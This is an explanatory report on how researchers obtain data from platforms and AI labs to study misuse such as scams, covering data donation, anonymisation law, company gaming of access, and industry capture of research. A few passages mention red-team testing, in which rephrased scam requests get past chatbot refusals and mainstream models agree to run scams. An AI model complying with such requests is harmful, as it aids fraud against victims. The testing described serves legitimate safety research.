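Researchers can bypass the lab by asking users for their chats, so the lab cannot choose the researchers or the questions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of their data, which they can then pass on.

Collections of donated conversations can be large. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. At a rate of one scam per 20,000 conversations, the first collection would contain about ten scams if its donors were typical of all users.

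People who donate their chat histories are unlikely to be typical users. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 767 of 2,884 eligible participants donated their ChatGPT history. When the researchers went back to those 767, they received 425 histories. People with something embarrassing to hide probably drop out at each stage, and a professional scammer would be very unlikely to take part. Donations are better suited to studying potential victims. They could show how often people paste a suspicious investment offer into a chatbot, and whether the reply warns them.

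Donors have to trust the research team with their chat histories, sometimes without being able to withdraw them later. Under the consent terms in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), donors could not have their histories deleted after donating them. The researchers kept no link between a person and a file, which made donors harder to identify but also made it impossible to find the file to delete. Donors also cannot consent for the friends, patients or customers mentioned in their chats.

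Public collections go further and let anyone read the conversations. The best known is WildChat, whose creators offered users free access to a chatbot if they agreed to share their chats. *WildChat* (2024) describes more than a million of these chats. The creators removed the personal details they could detect, scrambled internet addresses and gave locations no more precise than a state.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that later researchers found personal details in WildChat that the automatic cleaning had missed, and that the dataset's creators then removed more. Scrambling the addresses also does not fully prevent a person's chats from being linked. For *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), researchers linked conversations that they suspected came from one user at several addresses, though they did not try to identify anyone.

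Anyone can check a label against the text of the conversations in WildChat. A scam researcher could use it to measure a detector's false alarms before a lab ran the detector on private chats. WildChat cannot show how common misuse is on ChatGPT or Claude, because heavy users dominate it and *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that its free access may have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests.

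In Anthropic's pilot, the outside teams first tested their questions on WildChat. Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. A false-alarm rate measured on WildChat might therefore be wrong for Claude, and as we saw in the scam calculation, even a small error in that rate can badly distort the results.

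### What data protection law requires

The GDPR applies to personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. Researchers who receive such data have the duties that Article 40 applicants must document, including having a legal basis and storing the data securely. Stricter conditions apply to data about health and criminal offences, and a file of scam chats may contain both. The regulation doesn't cover anonymous data, so whether these rules apply depends on what counts as anonymous.

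In July 2026, the EU's data protection authorities proposed an answer through their joint board, the EDPB (2026). Its draft guidelines set out three tests, which Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026) summarises:

- **No record isolation.** No combination of details is unique to one person.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can connect a record to other data about the same person.
- **No inference.** Nobody can deduce anything specific and meaningful about an individual.

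Data that passes all three tests is anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to examine it further. Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. A set of coded chats might be personal data for OpenAI, which can look up the accounts, but anonymous for a university that has no realistic way to do so.

A table of monthly scam totals should easily pass the three tests if the numbers are large enough. Full conversations probably won't, because AI agents are now good at connecting small clues. The Dutch criminologist who wants to read flagged chats should therefore plan to handle personal data, even if names are removed. Anthropic uses the same tests to assess the clusters it releases.

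These rules may change. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz, while EU lawmakers were also discussing the definition of personal data. The board has separately drafted guidelines on scientific research, which should make researchers' duties clearer, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

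### The dispute over Google's search data

The most detailed European argument about anonymity concerns the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. Researchers cannot apply for this data, but the dispute shows how the choice of privacy rule can determine whether shared data is useful.

Google released a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words within 13 months. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google's approach removed between 90% and 100% of unique searches. Only one company took a licence, and it bought a small sample.

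On 16 July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to check the parts of a search separately instead. Google keeps a search if more than 50 users have typed each word, name or number in it and the search is not unusually long. The Commission calculated that the word-by-word test removes only 10% to 20% of unique searches. At least 999 other users must also have the same location, language and type of device as the person searching, and Google may link no more than three searches by the same person. Recipients must keep the data in a separate environment, promise not to identify anyone and undergo regular audits.

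Google said its security team took less than two hours to link searches to named people under an earlier draft. The Commission answered that Google had picked worst cases, had tested without the contracts and security controls, and had not shown that an attacker could identify randomly chosen users or large numbers of people. In its own report, the Commission gave one success rate for linking searches as 20% when the correct figure was about 50%, which it called a clerical error. After the consultation, it raised the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000.

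Lawyers still disagree about whether the result is anonymous. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* welcomes the changes but doubts that they meet the GDPR's standard, because a search made entirely of common words can still be unique. *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable*, also from Wolters Kluwer, makes the opposing case in its title. Both points are valid. A unique search identifies someone only if an attacker can connect it to a person, but a longer text gives the attacker more clues.

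Chats are much longer than searches, so neither filter would work well on them. Google's rule would delete nearly every conversation, since two people rarely write the same one. The Commission's rule would remove most scam letters, which are far longer than a normal search and contain invented names and web addresses that few other people have typed.

The Commission's combination of partial anonymisation, a separate environment, contracts and audits would transfer better. A lab could remove account details, avoid linking a user's chats and let vetted researchers read a sample of flagged conversations under those controls. The search rules anonymise the person who typed a search but not the people named in it, whom the GDPR still protects. In a scammer's chats, the people named may be the victims, so the lab should go further than the search rules and mask their details before any researcher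 reads the chats.

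## How companies and applicants can game access

Privacy filters remove records for good reasons, but a researcher who receives filtered data often cannot tell what else is missing, or whether the company left it out by mistake or to avoid embarrassment.

Gaming means meeting the formal terms of an access scheme while defeating its purpose. A company that hands over only its least damaging records, on time, is gaming the scheme. If a programming fault leaves out the more damaging records, the company has made an honest error, although the researcher reaches the same wrong answer. Gaming differs from error only in intent, which outsiders can rarely prove. Many cases fall between the two, as when a company adopts a rule for ordinary reasons and keeps it after researchers have pointed out what it hides. Even when the data is perfect, researchers who depend on a company may soften their questions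 or conclusions, a problem known as capture.

### Facebook's missing users

Social Science One, an academic consortium, gave researchers a Facebook dataset with more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links, according to King and Persily's announcement. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the American data left out about half of its US users, those without a detectable political leaning. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that researchers had been using the data for two years.

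Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the fault by comparing the dataset with a public report on Facebook's most popular posts. Researchers said they had lost months of work, and one reportedly feared that Facebook was undermining them on purpose (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). Facebook blamed a "technical error" (quoted in ETCentric, *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*).

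The effect of the fault supports Facebook's explanation. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected data and published the results as an addendum to the original paper. For December 2018, fake news made up 10% of clicks in the faulty data and 7% in the corrected data. The fault therefore made Facebook look worse, and the company would have had little reason to introduce it deliberately.

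Even the corrected figure was nearly three times too high. In a representative panel run by Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, fake news made up 2.5% of clicks from Facebook. The dataset gave a higher figure because it covered only links with at least 100 public shares, and people who see fake news are more likely to share it publicly. Facebook and the consortium had disclosed this rule from the start, but it distorted the result more than the accident did.

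### TikTok's research API

TikTok gives approved researchers data on public videos through an API, and several teams have checked its accuracy. Pearson, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the margin of error*, compared the API's data with what visitors saw on the website. In data collected before July 2024, the API regularly gave view counts at least a hundred times too low. It also omitted some public videos. Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias*, also found low view counts for videos by 14 comedians, but they used the API in April 2024, so their study cannot show whether the fault persisted.

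Some gaps in API data persisted. In *TikTok's Research API*, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) tested the API on about 260,000 videos from histories that TikTok users had donated. It initially returned nothing for 70,239 of them. The team scraped the public site and found that about 36% of these were no longer public. After repeated requests, roughly one in eight of the original videos was still public but unavailable through the API. TikTok's documentation excludes videos from Canada, which explains part of the gap. Nearly 10,000 of the missing videos were adverts, which a researcher studying scams would want to check first.

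When a batch of requests included a deleted video, TikTok's API sometimes failed to return public videos in the same batch, which looks like an ordinary bug. TikTok had not publicly explained the remaining gaps when the report came out, and the API's error messages gave no reasons, so researchers could not tell whether those gaps resulted from a fault or a policy. Entrena-Serrano and coauthors did not accuse TikTok of hiding anything.

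In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used accounts that imitated real users to record more than 4,000 posts that TikTok and Instagram recommended around two elections. They then searched for the same posts through the companies' research tools and could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

These figures do not show that the companies concealed posts. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to data from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. It has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would have included 97.5% of the Instagram posts. On TikTok, about 23% of the posts had been deleted or become unavailable by early March 2025, which probably explains most of the shortfall.

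Even so, the missing posts matter for misuse research, because platforms remove the scams they recognise. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything that the API no longer returns. Bekavac and Mayer also found that Instagram sent users' browsers data fields that seemed to concern the detection of AI-generated content, but Meta's research tool left them out.

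### Meta's cleaned-up searches

Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes internal Meta documents that give much stronger evidence of intent. Japanese regulators were using Meta's searchable Ad Library to look for scam adverts. Meta's staff identified the most popular keywords and celebrity names in searches that turned up such adverts, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. By the end, they found fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days.

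According to Reuters, Meta staff wanted problematic adverts to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". They later compiled keyword lists for other countries to "mimic what regulators may search for". Meta replied that removing scam adverts was not misleading, because the company also removes them from its platforms.

Removing the scam adverts did protect people. But if the documents are as Reuters describes them, Meta gamed the library by concentrating on the places where regulators would look, so the cleaner results revealed little about scams that used other words. This also affects flaggers such as Debunk.org, which search the library for scams. Meta also changed the library so that a search triggers a new check of the adverts it returns. A researcher who searches for scams may therefore cause Meta to remove some of them, which would change what the study is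 trying to measure.

### Narrow catalogues and changing services

A company can also limit research before it starts by listing very little in its DSA data catalogue. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025) notes that catalogues should disclose the data a company used to identify and reduce risks in its annual risk reports. Outsiders can check this by comparing the two. If Meta's risk report relied on a monthly count of scam complaints that its catalogue omitted, the catalogue would be incomplete. The omission might be careless or deliberate, and companies can use the dispute over what counts as "data" to argue for leaving things out.

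A study can also go wrong if the company changes its service partway through, as Facebook did during the 2020 US election studies. If OpenAI tightened its filters halfway through a test, the measured refusal rate would be an average across two different systems. Labs change their filters frequently, often to stop criminals, so a change during a study is weak evidence of gaming.

### Publishing only the best result

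Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. Users ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that developers could test several unreleased versions privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

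Choosing the highest score exaggerates a model's quality because every score is partly luck. If a developer tests N equally good versions, with scores s₁ to s_N, the expected value of the highest score is greater than the expected value of any one of them:

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[sᵢ]

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard error of about 10. With that much error, the top result among 27 identical versions would be about 20 points above the model's true score by luck.

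The size of the effect in practice is disputed. In their simulations, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but elsewhere their paper gives about 50 points for 20. Arena, which runs the site, replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. Arena has an interest in the matter, and so do the researchers, several of whom work at Cohere, which competes in the rankings.

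The private testing was deliberate, but it apparently broke no rule. Arena said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. Singh and colleagues believed that only some developers knew this.

Arena did criticise Meta for a separate problem, saying in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the company should have made clearer that the Llama 4 version on the site was customised to appeal to human voters. The ordinary version scored much worse, according to The Decoder. Meta evidently customised the model on purpose, but this does not prove that it meant to deceive anyone.

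A lab could make its safeguards look better by running many tests and publishing only the best result. Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests for investment scams, and the lab runs ten tests of 200 requests each. The best result would probably be about 84% by luck alone. If the lab published only that test, readers would overestimate how often the model refuses, even if every number in the report were correct.

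### Applicants with other purposes

The Cambridge Analytica affair is the standard warning about applicants. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app presented as research. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook also let such apps collect data about users' friends, and it later estimated that the affair had affected up to 87 million people. Kogan's company passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook said this broke its rules, while Kogan said he had changed the app's terms to allow commercial use and Facebook had not objected.

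Kogan was a real university academic, so checking his credentials would not have prevented this. Facebook could have reduced the harm by not letting the app collect friends' data, or by keeping the data on a system it controlled. Article 40's conditions on funding, proportionality and security offer some of this protection, but a coordinator still cannot be certain what a researcher will do with the results.

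When labs relax their safeguards for verified users, a criminal might pose as a researcher, or an approved member might share a login or start using the model for something else. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a successful impostor looks like an ordinary member. Labs therefore have good reason to keep monitoring these accounts after the initial check. How strict they need to be depends on how much the access would help someone misuse the model, which is little for writing scam letters but a great deal for breaking into computer systems.

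Trusted flaggers can act in bad faith too, for example by reporting a competitor's lawful adverts, although they risk losing their status.

### Comparing company data with a separate sample

Outside data revealed both Facebook's missing users and TikTok's missing videos. Suppose the Dutch criminologist asks Meta for a record of every investment advert it showed in the Netherlands in March, including those it later removed. Meta supplies a file of 30,000 adverts. Meanwhile, volunteers have installed software that records the adverts they see, and the criminologist has collected 400 investment adverts this way. All 400 should be in Meta's file. The invented results might look like this:

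| How long the advert ran | In the volunteers' sample | Found in Meta's file | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 48 hours | 160 | 80 | 80 (50%) |
| 48 hours or more | 240 | 220 | 20 (8%) |
| Total | 400 | 300 | 100 (25%) |

If the file contains three quarters of all the adverts, the true total is about 30,000 ÷ 0.75 = 40,000. Allowing for sampling error, it probably lies between 38,000 and 42,000. This assumes that the adverts the volunteers saw were no more likely than others to be in Meta's file. Volunteers are more likely to see widely shown adverts, and if Meta also records those more reliably, the estimate will be too low.

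What the missing adverts have in common can suggest why they are missing. Most of them ran only briefly, so Meta may have been slow to add new adverts to its records. Such a delay would be a serious flaw for scam research, because many scam adverts last only hours, but it would not prove that Meta had hidden the missing adverts. The criminologist would have better grounds for suspicion if almost all of them had drawn complaints from users.

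If 5% of the adverts were missing from Meta's file, a random sample of only 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing advert. Matching the two sets of records is harder. Bekavac and Mayer had to match some Instagram posts by hand because Meta's research tool and Instagram used different identifiers. The criminologist should therefore ask Meta to include the original advert numbers.

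A volunteer panel would include few scammers, so the criminologist would need another way to check OpenAI's records. The criminologist could send ChatGPT 200 scam requests from test accounts, then count how many appeared in the records OpenAI supplied. If OpenAI knew which accounts to expect, it could take special care with them, much as Meta did with regulators' searches. An independent body could keep the list of accounts secret until the test was over, but OpenAI might close the accounts before then.

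Researchers can collect larger independent samples, but this takes more work. For *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025), researchers collected about 5.2 million videos posted in a single hour, a near-complete set that others could compare with TikTok's own data. Many researchers who try this face legal uncertainty over scraping. A British taskforce has recommended clearer guidance on scraping and better ways for users to donate their data, according to *Final report* (Gardener, 2026).

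### Other countermeasures and their costs

Written definitions of the data, such as the codebooks that the DSA requires, help researchers notice problems. Writing them takes staff time, and they are only as reliable as the company that produces them. Facebook had told Social Science One's researchers that the data covered all its users. The claim was wrong, but it was clear enough for Giglietto to test.

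Keeping old model versions available, as Bucknall and Trager recommended, also lets others confirm that the lab released the version it tested. The lab has to pay to run old models, and some may have weaker safeguards. Researchers also need to test the current version, because most scammers will use that one.

Labs could also register each test before it begins and publish every result. Singh and colleagues proposed a similar rule for Chatbot Arena, along with a limit on how many private versions a developer could test at once, such as three. Arena did not accept a limit, but promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. This would remove much of the luck from the score but would not reveal how the discarded versions had performed. However, developers might test fewer experimental models if they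 had to publish every failure.

Logs of researchers' queries can expose someone who was given access to study scams but starts looking up named individuals instead. They can also show a company what its critics are investigating. According to Entrena-Serrano and colleagues, TikTok can monitor everything that researchers do in its own computing environment, and its staff check larger queries by hand before releasing the results. It would be safer for an independent body to keep the logs. The British taskforce has proposed a data intermediary, created by law, that could do this. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that the intermediary's governance, funding and technical design are not yet settled.

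Researchers can keep their own simple logs. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues checked ten missing TikTok videos every day for a month and published the results. Most of the videos remained unavailable, so a brief technical fault was unlikely to be the cause.

Auditors may inspect a company's internal systems, so they could check whether a research file matches the database it came from, which no outside sample can fully establish. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, at their own expense. But thorough audits are expensive, and an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient.

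Penalties give companies and applicants a reason to take these checks seriously. The European Commission can fine a company for negligent as well as intentional breaches of the DSA, so it does not have to prove that data was left out deliberately. Coordinators can end the access of researchers who break the conditions. But heavy penalties for every mistake could lead companies to hide errors and deter small charities from applying. Regulators should therefore punish concealment and slow correction more severely than the original mistake.

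## Dependence on the companies being studied

Capture occurs when research shifts towards the interests of whoever controls the researchers' access, funding or legal safety. Suppose OpenAI gives the Dutch criminologist a year of records on investment scams. Hoping to get a second year, the criminologist might study how scammers word their prompts rather than how often ChatGPT's safeguards fail. Both questions are worthwhile, but a study of the safeguards is more likely to embarrass OpenAI.

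### How permission could bend research

The usual argument goes as follows:

1. Researchers need the company's permission to obtain important evidence.
2. The company can refuse or withdraw that permission.
3. Researchers foresee this.
4. They therefore avoid awkward questions or soften their conclusions.

Researchers need a company's permission for some studies but not all. Experiments on a platform's features generally require the platform's cooperation, which is rare, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). An AI evaluator without special access can test only the commercial version of a model, whose safeguards may hide what the model can do, as Charnock and colleagues point out. But Squire showed without special access that mainstream models would run a scam.

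Companies have withdrawn access before. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's closure of CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to follow public posts. X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Companies have less control over access where a regulator can order it, as under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

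There is much less evidence that researchers change course in anticipation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that people who rely on a company's API may hesitate to publish findings from scraped data, but they do not count such cases. The reports that Longpre and colleagues gathered about AI researchers were informal. Dependence also does not always keep people quiet, since Apollo Research complained publicly about OpenAI's limits while it was still taking part in the company's pilot.

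The evidence that depending on companies shifts researchers' conclusions comes mostly from other industries. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) cites a review of studies on sugary drinks, obesity and diabetes. Most of the industry-sponsored studies found no effect, while nearly all the independent ones found a link. Independent researchers could study sugary drinks because anyone can buy them. Only OpenAI can count the scams in its records, so there might be no independent study to compare with a biased one.

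Capture can also happen when no researcher changes anything. A company can simply help those whose methods already suit it, which philosophers of science call industrial selection. Suppose 100 criminologists want to test a chatbot. Fifty send each scam request once and find that it refuses 95% of the time. The other fifty rephrase each refused request and find a refusal rate of 60%. The average across all 100 would be 77.5%. If the lab admits 16 of the one-try testers and four of the persistent ones, the average rises to 88%, although everyone has reported honestly. (The numbers are invented.)

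### The 2020 election studies

The best-documented case began in spring 2020, when Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to work with outside academics to study its effects on that year's US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University assembled the academic team. The founders of the Social Science One consortium had recommended them to Meta, and Stroud and Tucker recruited fellow members of the consortium, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*.

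The safeguards were unusually strong. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, describe four of them:

- The lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan and controlled the text.
- Meta could not block the publication of any result.
- The academics took no pay.
- The team registered its analysis plan publicly before the data became available.

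The first four papers came out in July 2023. For one of them, Nyhan and colleagues cut what 23,377 consenting Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months. This had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including polarisation and belief in false claims. For another, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues showed some users the newest posts first. These users saw more untrustworthy content, but their attitudes did not change significantly. In 2025, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reported another of the project's experiments, in which removing political adverts for the six weeks before the election had no detectable effects either.

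Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, wrote that the studies added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of the company's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Academics on the project disagreed with Meta's interpretation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison spent more than 500 hours in meetings and conducted 41 interviews as an independent observer of Meta's 2020 US election research partnership. He concluded in *Science* that the work was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project was not a model for future collaborations because the academics had "independence by permission". He stood by that verdict in an interview with Hendrix, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions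 About Social Media* (2023) credits the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence".

Wagner had set out conditions for truly independent research, and the project met few of them fully.

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| The study does not depend wholly on the company's money | Meta paid for the study, though not for the academics |
| Researchers have the raw data | They could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses, but they did not hold individual users' data |
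| Researchers can learn from insiders how the platform works | They learned a great deal, but perhaps not everything relevant |
| Researchers can guide the order of the work | Both sides agreed on the order, with Meta steering the discussion |

One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused to provide it for individual users. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, since another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld information or there had been a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

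The order of the papers is similarly ambiguous. Meta's researchers expected the experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing them first, which gave Meta favourable headlines. But the experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the easiest to place in a leading journal, so the academics had their own reasons to agree. Meta limited the research more clearly by refusing to let the academics design new features and test whether these reduced polarisation, so they could study only changes that Meta already knew how to make.

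### The dispute over the news feed

Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's normal algorithm with newest-first feeds. In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues challenged that study in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* During the experiment, Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the normal algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud, which Guess and colleagues did not report in their paper.

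The study had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first feed. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If the temporary changes caused that whole drop and applied throughout the experiment, the usual algorithm's advantage would shrink from about 41% to 22%:

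1 − (1 − 0.409) ÷ (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.22

This figure is rough because the drop began on election day, almost six weeks into the experiment, and because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Even on this calculation, the algorithmic feed showed less untrustworthy content. But the usual feed might have affected people's attitudes in ways that the altered one did not.

Guess and colleagues warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Heiss and Freiling report that Guess and colleagues later acknowledged that Meta's changes could have affected the findings. The warning was fair, but it omitted the fact that the algorithm had changed partway through the comparison.

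Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare Meta's feed changes to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures their pollution. The comparison accurately describes the effect on the results, but it is unfair if it implies that Meta meant to influence the study, because Meta had an obvious reason to act against election misinformation. The episode is better evidence that the academics' public plan did not bind Meta, which could change the feed without registering anything.

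Their complaint about statistics is weaker. In another of the project's experiments, people who left Facebook appeared to vote for Trump 2.6% less. The result was statistically significant at first (p = 0.015, against a threshold of 0.05), but not after a correction for testing many outcomes (p = 0.076). Meta's researchers had once used a looser threshold of 0.1 to report benefits to users' well-being. The contrast is awkward, but the correction is standard practice and the academics controlled the analysis.

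### How common industry ties are

The election project disclosed its ties to Meta. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) report in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* that many other studies leave such ties undisclosed. They examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. For each of the 1,210 authors, they searched public records for funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, employment at those companies, or joint work with their staff. They counted a paper as tied to a company if any author had such a link within the three to five years for which the journal requires disclosure.

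| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with a tie that the authors should have disclosed | 49% |
| Papers that revealed a tie anywhere in the text | 20% |
| Papers with a tie, among the 227 that declared no competing interests | 42% |
| Authors with at least one tie | 21% |
| Papers with an academic editor who had a recent tie | 35% |

Ties were highly concentrated, with the top 10% of authors accounting for 79% of all years of company funding and collaboration. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tied author, editor or reviewer. That figure is less certain, because they assumed that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

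The measure of ties is broad because it counts a joint paper with a Microsoft employee as a tie even if the new study concerns only Facebook. It is also incomplete, as just 14% of the years of company funding that editors listed on their CVs appeared in public records. The researchers disclosed that Google and Meta paid for two of them to stay at conferences and that Microsoft has funded their research centre.

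Nobody has yet shown that these ties predict a study's results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues tested only whether papers with such ties tended to cover particular topics. These papers were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms shape what spreads. Companies may steer researchers towards users' behaviour, or they may fund people who already study it. In scam research, the same pattern would mean many studies of gullible victims and few of weak safeguards.

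The evidence for AI is even more limited. The count of social media papers cannot be applied to research on chatbots, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite work that suggests extensive industry influence in computer science. Bucknall and Trager found that academics rarely had internal access to models, which is evidence that researchers depend on companies but not that their findings are biased.

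### What collaboration makes possible

Refusing to work with companies would also distort research, because some questions would go unanswered. Wagner said the election team could not have written many of its papers without Meta. He saw Meta's researchers freely suggest better methods, and the academics sometimes rejected their advice. Some members of the team had long criticized the company.

The project also produced unflattering results. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) describes "significant ideological segregation" in the political news that users saw. The critique of the feed study is a stronger example. Bagchi and colleagues used data obtained under an agreement with Meta to question a study that Meta had been promoting. Meta did not fund or review their work.

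Bak-Coleman and colleagues would keep some collaboration between researchers and companies, because it helps research reach real products. A lab that works with fraud experts can fix a weak safeguard within weeks. Heiss and Freiling would limit partnerships to subjects without a conflict of interest, such as technological innovation. This limit is too strict for misuse research, where almost every useful question could embarrass the lab.

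### Pressure from governments and funders

Governments can also capture research, because they control grants, visas and the law. On 23 December 2025, the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country. PBS's *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms* names them as Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner.

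The State Department relied on a law that lets it exclude foreigners whose entry could seriously harm US foreign policy, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Department of State imposes visa sanctions on individuals for alleged online censorship*. It accused the five people of leading efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing Americans' views. It also pointed to HateAid's role as a trusted flagger, SpaceDaily reported. France and Germany called the bans unacceptable intimidation (Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025)).

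Two court cases then produced different results. On 14 July 2026, Judge James Boasberg blocked a wider policy of denying visas to foreigners who study disinformation and hate speech online, or deporting them. *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers* (Raymond, 2026) reports that he found the policy probably violated the constitutional right to free speech. Boasberg wrote that researchers could reasonably fear for their immigration status "simply because they work in content moderation". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* lists the case as ongoing.

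Ahmed, a permanent US resident who lives in Washington, had sued separately and won a temporary order blocking his detention. On 8 September, Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the suit because she lacked jurisdiction, though she said Ahmed might well have a valid case. She left the order in place for five business days to allow time for an appeal (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*).

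Boasberg's ruling concerned a policy that covered researchers as well, although the US government can argue that it targeted campaigners and a regulator for pressing companies to remove speech, not scholars for their findings. A foreign criminologist at an American university might now prefer to study scams rather than political deepfakes, but nobody has measured how many people have changed topic.

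Public funding is also small and easy to withdraw. Bak-Coleman and colleagues put US federal grants for research on misinformation and disinformation at $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024 alone, though presumably mostly on products. The US government has since reduced or ended some of its grants for this research, so a researcher who avoids company money may find little to replace it.

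### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main remedies removes one kind of influence and leaves others in place.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent selection of projects | Admitting only friendly researchers | Restrict the data on offer |
| Pre-registration | Researchers quietly dropping or changing an analysis | Examine the data first, or change its service during the study |
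| No company veto over publication | Suppression of a finished paper | Refuse the data that would lead to an unwelcome one |
| Pooled funding | Rewarding individual researchers with grants | Deny access to the people the fund supports |
| An intermediary with legal powers | Cutting off a critic | Contest requests or supply poor data |

The election studies were pre-registered and the company had no veto, but the disputes were about matters that these safeguards don't cover. A project run by Meta and the Center for Open Science, an American non-profit, goes further by having journals review each study's plan in advance and promise to publish the results whatever they show. But the four chosen teams, who will study teenagers' well-being, cannot ask for the specific content that the teenagers saw. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that the studies therefore cannot detect harm from that content.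 Meta's internal research had already found that teenagers with body-image problems saw about three times as much material related to eating disorders as others did.

Heiss and Freiling propose independent agencies that would collect money from companies and decide which projects to fund. This would suit studies that need only a public model and funding. Contributions would have to be compulsory, because otherwise a company could stop paying after a critical report.

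For usage records, the most promising remedy is an intermediary between the lab and the researcher. For example, it could select a criminologist's project on scams, obtain the relevant usage records from OpenAI, and host them on its own secure system. OpenAI could object on privacy or security grounds, but the intermediary would make the final decision. It would also maintain the criminologist's access even if early results embarrassed OpenAI.

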